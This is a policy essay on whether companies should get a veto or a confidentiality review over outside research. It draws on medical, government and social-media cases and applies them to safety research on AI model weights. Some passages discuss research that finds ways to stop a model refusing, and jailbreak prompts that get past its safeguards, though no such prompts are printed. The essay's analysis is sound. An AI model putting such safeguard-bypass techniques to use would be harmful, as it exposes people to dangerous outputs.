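King and Persily's model offers a partial answer by giving the company influence over the topic instead of control over the results. It suits questions that a company is willing to have studied. King and Persily doubt that many companies would support research designed solely to evaluate their conduct unless it also helped them improve their products. A safety study would often help, since the developer could use it to fix the model, but a study of whether the developer had misled the public in its risk report might not.

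The EU's approach answers the objection more fully, because a company covered by the law cannot simply refuse. But it applies only to the largest services and to certain risks, and it is slow. The coordinator's 80 working days come to 16 weeks, and the company receives the request only after that. By then an AI developer may have released a new model.

### Details that are dangerous whoever publishes them

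A prompt that makes a model give instructions for a weapon is as dangerous in an independent paper as in a developer's report. If researchers may publish whatever they like, the only protection is their own judgement. Most would probably leave the prompt out, but one careless team would be enough to spread it.

The position is easier to defend if it denies a say only to the holder, so that someone with no stake in the results could still withhold the prompt. King and Persily's commission and the EU's coordinators come close to this, but they make most of their decisions before the research begins. Deciding early works when people know in advance what is sensitive, as with patient records or a list of trade secrets. With model weights, the danger may lie in what the researchers discover. A team with permission to study why a model refuses some requests might find an easy way to stop it refusing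 anything, and nobody could have raised that risk when the team applied.

Research on weights therefore also needs some check at the end, and the developer may have to take part, because its staff may be the only people who can tell whether a technique would work on other models. This is a problem for critics who would not show the developer anything before publication. They could limit what the developer sees by having the team send only the passages that might be dangerous. In the invented example, the developer would see the prompts but not the 30% failure rate or the criticism of its risk report.

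## Whether review rights lead to suppressed results: evidence from medicine and government

The case for or against a veto depends partly on how often data holders would use it to hide unwelcome results. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and government, where the organisation with a say over publication is usually a sponsor, which pays for the study and often owns the data. Some researchers have counted the agreements that give sponsors this say, and others have asked scientists how often sponsors interfered. Letters and contracts from a few disputes also show what the sponsors did.

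### How common the rights are

A research ethics committee must approve a clinical trial's protocol, or written plan, before the trial starts. Protocols often state who may publish the results, so anyone with access to them can check whether the later papers mention the sponsor's rights.

*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 paper by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examines 44 company-initiated trials with protocols from 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, so 40 of the 44 trials (91%) were constrained in some way. None of the published papers mentioned these terms. A further 44 protocols from 2004 had similar constraints.

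According to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), all the trials from 1994–95 had led to a publication. The sample therefore left out any trial whose sponsor had prevented any publication, so it shows how many sponsors could have blocked a paper but not how many did.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could reject the researchers' papers or at least review them first.

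The 86% includes both rights to veto publication and rights to comment. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to report the two separately, but they merged them because the protocols were worded so ambiguously. Researchers who signed such a protocol may not have known which power the company had either.

For 268 of the trials with a readable agreement, the team also found a published paper and compared the two.

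| What the protocol recorded | Paper reported a company right to review or reject | Paper suggested no constraints | Paper did not mention an agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could review or reject papers | 45 | 18 | 177 | 240 |
| No constraints | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 |

Most papers gave readers no information about constraints on publication. Only 25 suggested there were none, and 18 of those came from trials whose protocols recorded some. Companies could also influence papers without a formal right of review, since 260 of the 388 published trials in the study had at least one company employee as a co-author, who could argue over the wording.

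Researchers published 61% of the trials in which the company could review or reject papers, and 72% of those without constraints. However, only 39 trials were free of constraints, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers published 56% of the remaining 215 trials, whose protocols mentioned no agreement or pointed to a separate document. Some of those may have had restrictive contracts that Kasenda and colleagues never saw. The team did not ask researchers whether a company had used its rights, and companies may also have had conclusions softened in papers that were published.

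American medical schools described stricter standards. In 2004 Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 122 of them, and 107 responded. According to Kasenda and colleagues' summary, about 85% would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Croasdale (2005) reports in *Drug trial agreements called into question* that many schools still let sponsors influence publication in other ways. A school that refuses vetoes may accept a right to comment, so this survey does not contradict the European and Canadian figures. It also measured what schools said they would sign, and administrators can miss a forbidden clause in an actual contract.

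A right to publish is also less useful to researchers who can't see all the data. In an earlier survey of US medical schools, a team at Duke University found that a median of only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors in multi-site studies independent access to all the trial data. Duke Health reports that most agreements secured access only to data from the researchers' own site.

Contracts outside drug trials gave sponsors similar powers. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, cites a Carnegie Mellon study of research centres that universities ran with companies. Of the signed agreements, 35% let the sponsor delete information from a publication, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both, so 58% allowed at least one.

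### What researchers report

Surveys of researchers give a better idea of how often sponsors interfere. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Half replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions about suppression, 18 reported at least one of seven kinds of interference by a funder.

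| What the funder did | Researchers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish unfavourable results | 9 |
| Asked for changes to the conclusions | 6 |
| Delayed reporting until a better time | 5 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 |
| Asked the researcher to leave out unfavourable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged presentations to interested groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to the methods or analysis | 2 |

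The true rate could be well above or below 18%. If none of the authors who didn't respond to the survey had experienced interference, the rate would be 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 59%. The survey counted even "a little" interference, and a funder's reluctance to publish may have been expressed in just one awkward conversation. But the survey included only authors who had published their trials, so it missed anyone whose funder had stopped publication completely. Some people will also have forgotten what happened, or feared losing future grants if they reported it. McCrabb and colleagues think that 18% is too low, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from their data.

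No one with industry funding reported interference. This is weak evidence of how companies behave when their own product is at stake, because trials of this kind seldom test a company's product. Researchers funded by government agencies whose main job was something other than research reported interference most often, at 28%, compared with 19% of those funded by dedicated research agencies. An agency that runs a health programme has a stake in whether it works, which could explain the difference, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance. McCrabb and colleagues did not compare contracts with and without a veto, so they cannot say whether a veto makes interference more likely.

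They cite several other surveys with similar results:

- In 2006, 21% of Australian public health researchers said that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. Fewer than half of those invited took part.
- Among Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, against 5% of those in universities. Much of it concerned internal communication and the media.
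- In Canada, 24% of federal scientists said that someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report in the previous five years.

The lowest estimate comes from a US survey of about 2,100 life scientists by David Blumenthal and colleagues, which Rennie discusses. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of this group, or about 5% of the whole sample, said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. It is unclear whether the sponsors or the scientists wanted the delay. Scientists can have their own reasons to hold back a disappointing result, and banning sponsors' vetoes would not remove those reasons.

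### Delayed research in the UK government

In *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry for the charity Sense about Science, the former Court of Appeal judge Stephen Sedley investigated whether the UK government was holding back research it had commissioned from outsiders. He used freedom of information requests to ask departments what they had commissioned and published. Only four of the 24 gave full lists, and ten said finding the information would cost too much.

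Without those records, Sedley could not calculate how often departments delayed or withheld studies. He found no recent evidence of indefinite suppression and thought that most external studies probably came out without undue delay. But he found good evidence that departments had delayed some of them, and described nine cases, most of which had already been in the news. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Jill Rutter attributes most of the trouble to poor record-keeping but accepts that there were some cases of managed delay.

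The handling of a study of food banks shows how a department can use a quality check to delay a result. Researchers led by the University of Warwick finished the study, a review for the environment department, and the steering committee approved it in June 2013. In July a welfare minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more of them. The unpublished review contradicted him, pointing instead to sudden financial crises, often after changes to people's benefits. The department published it in February 2014 and blamed the delay on peer review. The researchers replied that the first reviews had been positive and that the later objections concerned the effect on policy. Their contract appears to have let the department prevent publication without giving a reason.

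Delay can also result from terms that researchers accept willingly. In March 2013, a team at the University of Sheffield gave ministers a draft study on alcohol prices. It estimated that after ten years a minimum price of 45p per unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year, while a ban on selling alcohol below cost would prevent about 15. The government chose the ban in July, on the day the study came out. The researchers said that nobody had barred them from publishing, but that they had agreed from the start to wait for the government's announcement. The public therefore could not use the study to argue about the decision before it was made.

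In 2007 the Home Office refused to publish a University of Bristol study that advised against raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. The home secretary said she and two reviewers had found unsupported statements and a biased sample in the first draft. The researchers revised the report and published it themselves later that year. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change for lack of evidence. Sedley thinks the Home Office should have published the report alongside its own criticisms. This would have served the public better than the refusal, even if every criticism was fair.

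Sedley's example of redaction is an internal report on shale gas. The environment department released it in 2014 with large sections removed, and critics accused the department of hiding evidence that drilling would lower house prices. The department argued that officials needed room to discuss early ideas. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator with the power to read the missing passages, rejected that argument and ordered the department to publish the whole report. The department did so about a year after releasing the redacted version, and the evidence was missing from debate in the meantime.

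These cases do not show that every review right is harmful. According to Sedley's witnesses, research contracts usually bar the department from "unreasonably" withholding permission to publish, and some provide for a month's notice. Sedley accepts a short, agreed reading period, as long as ministers do not ask people to trust a policy based on results they cannot see.

Jonathan Portes, an economist who gave evidence, warned that ministers would commission much less independent research if they knew publication was automatic. There is a similar worry that data holders might refuse access if they lose control over publication. Sedley answers that departments with public registers of their research are among those that do the most research. This is some evidence against Portes's warning, but departments that value research may be more willing to keep a register. When the House of Lords discussed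 Sedley's report in 2017, the government replied that departments could already publish on its website, according to Parallel Parliament (2017).

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

The two best-known disputes in medicine are atypical. They are known because the researchers resisted, and researchers who give in leave little evidence of a dispute. The records of these two cases are useful because they show how sponsors applied pressure, including in ways their contracts did not provide for.

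The first dispute was about Synthroid, a synthetic thyroid hormone that dominated a market worth $600 million a year. Its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that competing products were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, who had published a letter favourable to the drug, and she agreed to compare it with three competitors. Her contract made the data confidential and barred her from publishing them "without written consent" from Flint, so the company could block publication for any reason.

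By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four products were equivalent. Her team estimated that switching patients to the cheaper ones might save $356 million a year. Rennie reports that Boots, which had taken over the study's sponsor, Flint, then spent four years attacking the study. Boots listed scores of supposed faults and complained to the university's leaders, who investigated twice and found only minor problems. Dong made many changes to satisfy the company, then sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994.

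JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before, citing impending legal action by Boots. The company denied making threats. The university's lawyers had told Dong that it would not defend her team if Boots sued. University rules prohibited sponsors from vetoing publication and gave them only 30 days to comment, plus another 60 for a patent application. But no central office had checked her contract when she signed it, and a previous university lawyer had told her that the veto clause was unlikely to cause a problem.

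In March 1995 the chemicals company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Soon afterwards, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data without acknowledging her team. They concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. One of these employees was an associate editor of the journal that published the analysis.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. That November the US drug regulator told Knoll it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed that same month to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, next to a letter in which Knoll apologised for the obstruction. Knoll still disputed the conclusions. A large class-action lawsuit followed, according to The Nation.

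Rennie puts the total delay at about seven years. The veto directly accounts for 27 months of it, from the planned publication date to the actual one. More than three years had already passed before Dong submitted the paper, and much of that time was spent dealing with the company's complaints. A right to comment can therefore delay publication by years if it has no deadline and the researchers try to satisfy the data holder before they publish.

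The company's president defended the veto, saying, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Rennie, a deputy editor of JAMA who had no sympathy with the company, accepts that the study was imperfect. Average hormone levels were similar on all four products, but individual patients' levels differed. That might matter to a doctor thinking of switching someone's pills, but doctors could weigh the objection only once they could read the paper.

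Few of Dong's colleagues could help. Rennie reports that the American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking the company to allow publication. He also struggled to find expert reviewers who had no financial ties to Knoll.

### Nancy Olivieri's dispute with Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, studied deferiprone, a drug for patients whose regular transfusions cause iron to build up in their organs. The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). The association had taken Olivieri's side in the dispute, but the inquiry examined hundreds of original documents, and the report explains the basis for its findings.

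The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials in Toronto under different contracts.

| | Randomised trial | Long-term trial |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | April 1993 | October 1995 |
| Control over results | Apotex's consent needed during the trial and for one year afterwards | No confidentiality clause |
| Power to end the trial | At any time | At any time |

The 1993 clause barred disclosure "to any third party" without Apotex's permission, according to Schafer (2020). It complied with the University of Toronto's policy at the time.

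By early 1996, the drug seemed to be losing its effect in 12 of 19 patients in the long-term trial. Olivieri sent Apotex her analysis in February. The company disagreed and thought that about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. The chair of the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients, and on 20 May she submitted revised consent forms. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

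The evidence of risk came from the trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause. CAUT concludes that Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about those data, and that nobody seems to have realized this at the time. A careful reading of the two contracts might have weakened the threat considerably, but the legal warning frightened people about as much as a real veto would have.

Olivieri told her patients and the regulators anyway. She published two abstracts in December 1996, about ten months after sending Apotex the analysis. In early 1997 she found a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and received more warnings. On legal advice she withdrew an abstract from a conference that April. She put it back in after learning that a former collaborator and an Apotex employee were presenting favourable results from the same trials.

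Her publications were therefore delayed by months, not years, but Apotex did more lasting damage by ending the trials. They were the only trials of the drug that had measured liver iron and examined liver tissue from the start. The company's own expert panel urged it to restart them to find out which patients benefited, but the company refused. Ending a study prevents anyone from obtaining the result, while a veto only keeps an existing result from readers. In the Danish sample, 16 of the 44 protocols from 1994–95 let the sponsor stop the trial at any time and for any reason.

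Neither the hospital nor the university supported Olivieri effectively until 1999. During the dispute, the university was negotiating a donation from Apotex. By 1998 the two had agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its hospitals, but they suspended the talks when the dispute became public. CAUT warns that administrators seeking such a gift may find it hard to stay objective. A review commissioned by the hospital criticised Olivieri in December 1998, and the hospital briefly removed her as director of her programme. CAUT later found that the review had relied on incorrect and false testimony.

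The 2001 inquiry concluded that Apotex should not have tried to stop Olivieri from disclosing the risks. When the inquiry reported, Apotex had still not withdrawn its warnings, and the company and Olivieri were suing each other. The university announced in 2001 that it would no longer allow clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks to patients. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) covers a later complaints decision and Olivieri's exoneration.

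### What would carry over to AI developers

A drug company that sponsors a trial pays for it and often runs it, while an AI developer may only grant access. The closest match in the contract studies is a small group of trials that investigators ran themselves, with free drugs or other help from a company. Of the 39 protocols for these trials that mentioned a publication agreement, 10 (26%) gave the company a right to review or reject papers, compared with 92% of such protocols for company-run trials. Companies that only helped with a trial therefore often did without this right. But an AI developer that gives safety researchers access to its weights has as much at stake as Boots did, because the research tests its own product.

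Another team could have bought the four thyroid drugs and repeated Dong's trial, but nobody can repeat an experiment on private weights without the developer's permission. Olivieri's position is closer to that of a researcher using private weights, because Apotex controlled the supply of the unlicensed drug she was studying. A developer that could end access to the weights at any time could likewise stop a study before there was a draft to review, and a ban on vetoing publication would not prevent this.

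As a doctor, Olivieri had a duty to tell patients about risks, and the ethics board supported her on that ground even though the sponsor disagreed with her analysis. An AI evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in a model may lack that support, because they have no patients and a confidentiality clause may bar them from warning anyone. Evaluators from small nonprofits may also have less legal help than Dong and Olivieri, who both struggled to get any from large universities.

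Outside pressure did much to end the longest delays. Knoll relented after the press and the drug regulator intervened, and the environment department published its full report after the Information Commissioner ordered it to. How well such pressure would work in AI depends on whether a regulator can demand withheld findings and challenge a developer's public statements.

Delay would usually do more harm in AI, because developers replace their models often. Dong's findings were still useful to patients in 1997, almost 40 years after Synthroid went on sale.

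Boots and Apotex mainly disputed the quality of the research, whereas some of an AI developer's requests to cut dangerous details or trade secrets will be justified. This difference makes it harder to predict from the medical cases how often developers would abuse a veto, and harder for outsiders to notice the abuse.

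## Whether a confidentiality check can be kept apart from judging the findings

Most people in this debate accept some checks on papers before publication, such as for patients' identities or instructions for an attack. They disagree about whether a company can do this without also judging the results. Supporters of a narrow check point to statistical agencies, whose staff can count the people behind a table cell without judging what the table shows. Sceptics reply that a company's secrets include facts about how its products behave, and that unwelcome findings are often such facts. Social media platforms have tried to write narrow checks into their contracts with researchers, and their experience is the closest test so far.

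### Facebook's data agreement

Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* appears to set up an ordinary disclosure check. Universities had to sign it before their researchers could use the company's data through Social Science One. Researchers are "expected to publish" their results. They must show Facebook each draft at least 30 days ahead, and the company may review it "solely" to identify confidential information or personal data that the researchers need to remove. After that, they have the right to publish.

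King and Persily, who negotiated the terms, called the check a privacy review and expected it to find nothing, because the data already had strong protections. They promised that members of their commission would say so publicly if Facebook abused the review.

But the agreement covers much more than privacy. It defines confidential information as "any nonpublic information" that researchers obtain in connection with a project, including information about Facebook's products, policies, platforms and practices. The information must also be labeled confidential, but Facebook can apply the label itself, and has 30 days to do so for anything it did not disclose in writing. The agreement exempts information that is already public, or that the researchers already knew, received from someone else or developed without Facebook's help. None of these exceptions covers research findings or evidence that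 the company has misled the public.

Suppose a study finds that Facebook shows political adverts to pensioners twice as often as the advertisers requested. The finding identifies nobody and is the kind of result that researchers are expected to publish under the agreement, but it is also nonpublic information about one of Facebook's practices. The agreement does not specify which of these descriptions determines how the finding is treated.

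Researchers who thought Facebook had wrongly marked a passage as confidential could publish it anyway, but at a large legal risk. The agreement rules out most claims for indirect losses, except after a wilful breach of confidentiality, and the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's costs. A university's lawyers would be unlikely to recommend publishing a passage that Facebook had told the researchers to remove.

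Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Meta's *Policy guide* (2022) repeats that the company has no right to approve publications in advance, and explains that its staff mark the parts of a draft that must be removed. The 30-day review takes place before researchers submit a paper to a journal, so Meta sees the results before the journal's reviewers do. Researchers must also send Meta any code and other files they want to share, and should send the paper again if they make material changes. A paper with two material revisions could therefore go through three reviews, taking up to 90 days in total.

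### Why the Princeton team withdrew

In March 2021, researchers at Princeton University asked for Facebook data to study how platforms had spread or limited political adverts during the 2020 US elections. In *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues report that Facebook told them the agreement for using the data was "strictly non-negotiable" and was required by a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Facebook had reached that settlement after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the personal data of some 87 million users. When the team objected that the settlement contained no such requirement, Facebook conceded that its reasons were commercial.

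The researchers then asked whether Facebook would consider information about how campaigns had targeted their adverts confidential. Their study was about this targeting, so if Facebook said yes, it could have removed the main findings. By August they had received no answer, and they withdrew. They had also learned that another project had negotiated the review clause out of its agreement.

According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, the Princeton team and the university's lawyers feared they would be unable to publish any findings about how the targeting tools worked or how Facebook set its prices. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos saw no point in spending six months on research that the team could not publish.

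Facebook told Digiday that it did not restrict researchers' questions or conclusions, and that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed the agreement. It added that it had not so far rejected a paper in these reviews. The lack of rejections is some evidence of restraint, but the agreement gave Facebook no right to reject papers. The number of passages it had asked researchers to remove would be more informative, but Facebook did not give it.

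After the team published its complaint, Facebook said the research could go ahead, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. By then the project had changed direction. Facebook may never have intended to cut the findings, but the researchers had to decide whether to spend months on the work without knowing whether it would, which Facebook could have told them in one sentence at the start.

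Later that year Meta launched a new research tool for public data that did not require the agreement. In *Investigating Facebook* by Murgia, Criddle and Murphy (2021), the company says that it still reviews papers based on sensitive user data. It says it would never ask academics to modify their findings but would point out "proprietary or identifying information" for removal. Removing a user's name leaves the findings intact, but this distinction would not have helped the Princeton team, whose finding might itself have been proprietary.

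### The 2020 election study

Meta gave a different group of academics much stronger guarantees for a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The company paid the research costs, but the academics took no money from it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, sets out the rules in its supplement. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur, described further limits in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

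| Stage | Meta's power | The academics' power |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the team | No veto over the academics | Two chairs chose the other members |
| Planning | Legal, privacy and feasibility reviews before any analysis | Final say over the registered research plans |
| Data and analysis | Held the raw data and ran most of the first analyses | Checked the code and chose the methods |
| Drafts | Could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information | Final say over the text |

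Meta also agreed publicly not to approve or refuse papers based on their findings. Another rule kept the results from Meta employees outside the research team until shortly before publication, so the executives with the most to lose had little time to press for changes. Both rules were serious attempts to separate the confidentiality check from judgement of the results.

Meta requested no changes to the advertising paper after its review, but the paper already lacked a chart that the researchers had included in their registered plan, showing how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta regards those figures as "sensitive business information" and would not release them. Instead, it supplied each person's time divided by the sample average, so a user with a score of 1.5 spent 50% more time than average. Readers of the resulting chart can compare light and heavy users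 but can't tell whether the average was 20 minutes a day or 60.

The company can withhold a number before anyone writes a draft, so a clean final review does not mean that it withheld nothing. Readers know about the missing minutes only because the academics had registered a plan and then listed every departure from it. The omission probably did little harm to a study of how adverts affect voters, but it would have removed the main result from a study of whether people spend too long on Facebook.

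#### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. He called the academics' position "independence by permission". He had watched 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews, so his verdict is based on more evidence than most outside opinions of such a project.

Wagner's reasons mostly concern decisions that Meta made before there were any findings to review. Meta let the academics test existing features, such as showing posts in chronological order, but not invent new ones. The academics also did not have the raw data on individual users. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something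 back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

Meta's staff also recommended finishing the experiments first, and the academics agreed. The staff told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals.

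Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Some evidence supports this claim. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that several researchers, and Wagner himself, said Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. When Meta wanted to publish its own interpretation before the papers came out, the academics objected and the company waited.

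Wagner told Hendrix that research that involves reading people's posts makes Meta nervous "for privacy reasons plus public relations reasons". Both motives can be present in the same refusal, and the people refusing may not know which one was decisive. A rule that allows objections only on privacy grounds would not help much in such cases, because the privacy objection is real.

The academics on the project had agreed not to present results at conferences before publication. When the papers took longer than expected, Meta allowed presentations if its privacy staff checked the slides first. In return, Meta's researchers could share those results inside the company, so executives might learn of later findings sooner.

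### Courtesy copies at TikTok and YouTube

Other platforms have asked to see papers without claiming a right to cut them. In *Comparing Platform Research API Requirements*, Lurie (2023) examined the terms for research interfaces, which let approved academics download platform data automatically. TikTok wanted a copy at least 30 days before publication "for courtesy". YouTube asked researchers to make reasonable efforts to send one seven days before publication, and expressly gave up any editorial discretion. Of the terms Lurie compared, only Meta's agreement for Social Science One mentioned removing confidential information from a paper.

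Under these terms, the company cannot cut anything, so it does not need to define what is confidential. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* still criticises TikTok's version, because in 30 days the company could reanalyse the work with its own data and have a rebuttal ready before the paper appeared. A sound rebuttal would benefit readers, but the researchers could not check it without the same data.

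TikTok's current position is less clear. According to its *Research Tools* page in December 2025, applicants must meet confidentiality requirements and accept separate terms of service. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* mentions compulsory prepublication review among the clauses that critics have attacked, but this does not establish whether the 30-day rule from 2023 still applies. Since January 2025, Democracy Reporting International has used a separate TikTok system for civil society organisations because the ordinary interface is open only to academics.

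### What research on weights can reveal

AI developers most fear losing their models' weights, but a paper is too small to contain them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while the text and tables of a long paper might take up 200 kilobytes. It would take ten million such papers to hold the whole model, or 2.5 million if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

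A secure computing system can therefore guard against this kind of theft by limiting how much data leaves it, and nobody has to read the findings to enforce the limit. In this respect, weights are easier to protect than patient records, where a single number in a table can reveal one person's diagnosis.

Facts about the weights are much smaller than the weights themselves, and a paper can reveal them without stating them. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and the number of layers is part of its architecture. A chart that plots some measurement at every layer shows readers how many there are, even if the number appears nowhere in the text. If the methods section records that the weights filled two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, readers can calculate that the model has a trillion parameters. This resembles differencing, in which two harmless figures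 reveal a third, and a checker has to know the subject well to notice that it has happened.

Research on weights can also expose training methods. Researchers might compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared. To explain the behavior, they may have to describe what the developer did at that stage. They may also find that the model can reproduce passages from its training data, which shows what the developer trained it on.

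The most dangerous findings concern safeguards, because a team that studies how a model refuses harmful requests may learn how to stop it refusing. How much harm publication would do depends on what readers already have. A prompt that gets past the safeguards works for anyone with an account, while a change to the weights works only for people who have the weights. But the same change might work on a stolen copy, or on other models whose weights anyone can download.

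A size limit can miss a problem with supporting files. The team might want to release a million of the model's answers so that others can check its work. At two kilobytes each, the answers would take up two gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the weights, but a competitor could use them to train its own model to answer in the same way. The developer could fairly object to releasing the full set, and the team could instead release a sample large enough for readers to check its scoring.

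### The invented example in full

In the invented case from the beginning, the developer's risk report gives a failure rate of 2%, and a team with access to the model's weights finds 30%. The team's draft contains (a) the failure rates, (b) the prompts that cause the failures, (c) details of architecture and training, and (d) the judgement that the risk report is wrong.

Suppose the team asked the model 1,000 questions. Half closely resembled questions that the developer had used in training, and half were new.

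| Questions | Number asked | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| New | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The table shows why the two failure rates differ. The developer's 2% is accurate for questions the model had practised, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles anything else.

Suppose the contract lets the developer remove only personal information, working instructions for getting past safeguards, and unpublished technical details that a competitor could copy. A checker who applied that list honestly might sort the draft as follows.

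| Part of the draft | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| (a) The overall failure rate of 30% | Pass |
| (a) The separate rates of 2% and 58% | Dispute |
| (b) The prompts | Cut, at least until the developer has blocked them |
| (c) The architecture and the training method | Cut |
| (c) The fact that the training questions resembled the test | Dispute |
| (d) The judgement that the risk report is wrong | Pass |

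The prompts are the easiest part, because someone could copy them and cause harm the same day. The team can still describe in general terms what kind of request they contain and how often they work. Most of (c) is also simple, because readers don't need the number of layers or the order of the training stages to understand that the model is unsafe.

The resemblance between the training questions and the test is a harder case, because the developer can truthfully object that the contents of its training data are secret. But a competitor would learn almost nothing from one sentence reporting the resemblance, since every developer knows that practising on a test improves the score. A careful checker would leave that sentence in and remove how many questions there were, where they came from and how the developer used them.

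If the checker also removed the sentence, the separate rates would be unlabelled. Readers would see that the model failed 2% of one set of questions and 58% of another, but not why. The developer could then suggest that the team had simply written harder questions. The paper would still contain the judgement in (d), but with little to support it.

#### When a failure rate is also a business secret

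The developer could truthfully call the overall failure rate commercially sensitive, even though it seems clearly safe to publish under a confidentiality check. Suppose the developer sells the model to 400 companies for $50,000 a year each, and 40 of them leave after reading that it fails 30% of the time. The developer loses $2 million a year. A competitor whose own model fails 20% of the time also learns that it is ahead, and can advertise that or spend less on improving its model.

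One possible compromise, based on Meta's treatment of minutes, is to publish a ratio and withhold the figure. The team could report that the model fails 15 times as often as the developer claims. Here, readers could still calculate the 30% failure rate, because the developer's 2% is already public. If the developer had never published a rate, the ratio would hide too much. A model that fails 15 times as often as an earlier version might have gone from 2% to 30%, or from 0.01% to 0.15%, and customers would react very differently.

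A better way to sort such cases is to ask how publication would cause harm. Publishing a training method harms the developer only if a competitor copies it, and publishing a prompt does so only if an attacker tries it. A published failure rate drives customers away as soon as they believe it, and they are right to believe it if it is accurate. When the whole loss comes from people learning the truth about the product, the developer is objecting to the finding, even if the contract classes it as confidential information.

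This test is imperfect, because the competitor that spends less on safety is using the failure rate even though it has copied nothing. The test is harder still to apply to detailed rates. If the team divided its results by topic, attackers could use a table showing that the model fails most often on one kind of dangerous request to decide where to start. That table would also be the most embarrassing part of the paper and the most useful to customers who work on that topic. A checker could ask the team to combine some topics, as statisticians combine small groups, and keep the overall rate.

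### How far a closed list could go

Disclosure rules for statistics work fairly well because everyone knows in advance what the secret is, and a checker can often test for it with arithmetic. Some secrets about a model's weights are nearly as easy to define. Before the research starts, a developer can list what it wants to protect, such as the number of parameters, the number of layers, the computing power used in training and the training methods. A checker can then look for those items in the draft, including any that readers could work out from a chart, and leave everything else in.

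Facebook's agreement shows why a short list of grounds is not enough. It had only two, and one could cover almost anything researchers learned about the company. A closed list needs to name particular items, and it should also name what is never confidential. For access to model weights, that would include the overall results of safety tests and any evidence about whether the developer's public statements are true. Such a clause would have settled the Princeton team's question in advance.

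A list of confidential items cannot include discoveries that nobody has made yet, so a developer will reasonably want one general ground for objecting to new and dangerous techniques. Applying that ground requires judgement, unlike checking a minimum cell count. Whether a technique would help an attacker depends on what attackers already know, and honest experts may disagree. The contract can at least limit the ground to instructions that someone could follow, so that it never covers the fact that the model failed.

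A list of permitted cuts to a paper also doesn't affect what the developer shows the researchers. Meta withheld its minutes and network data without changing a draft. In the invented example, the developer could refuse to show the team the training questions. The paper would then pass every check, and the team would not know why its result differed from the developer's.

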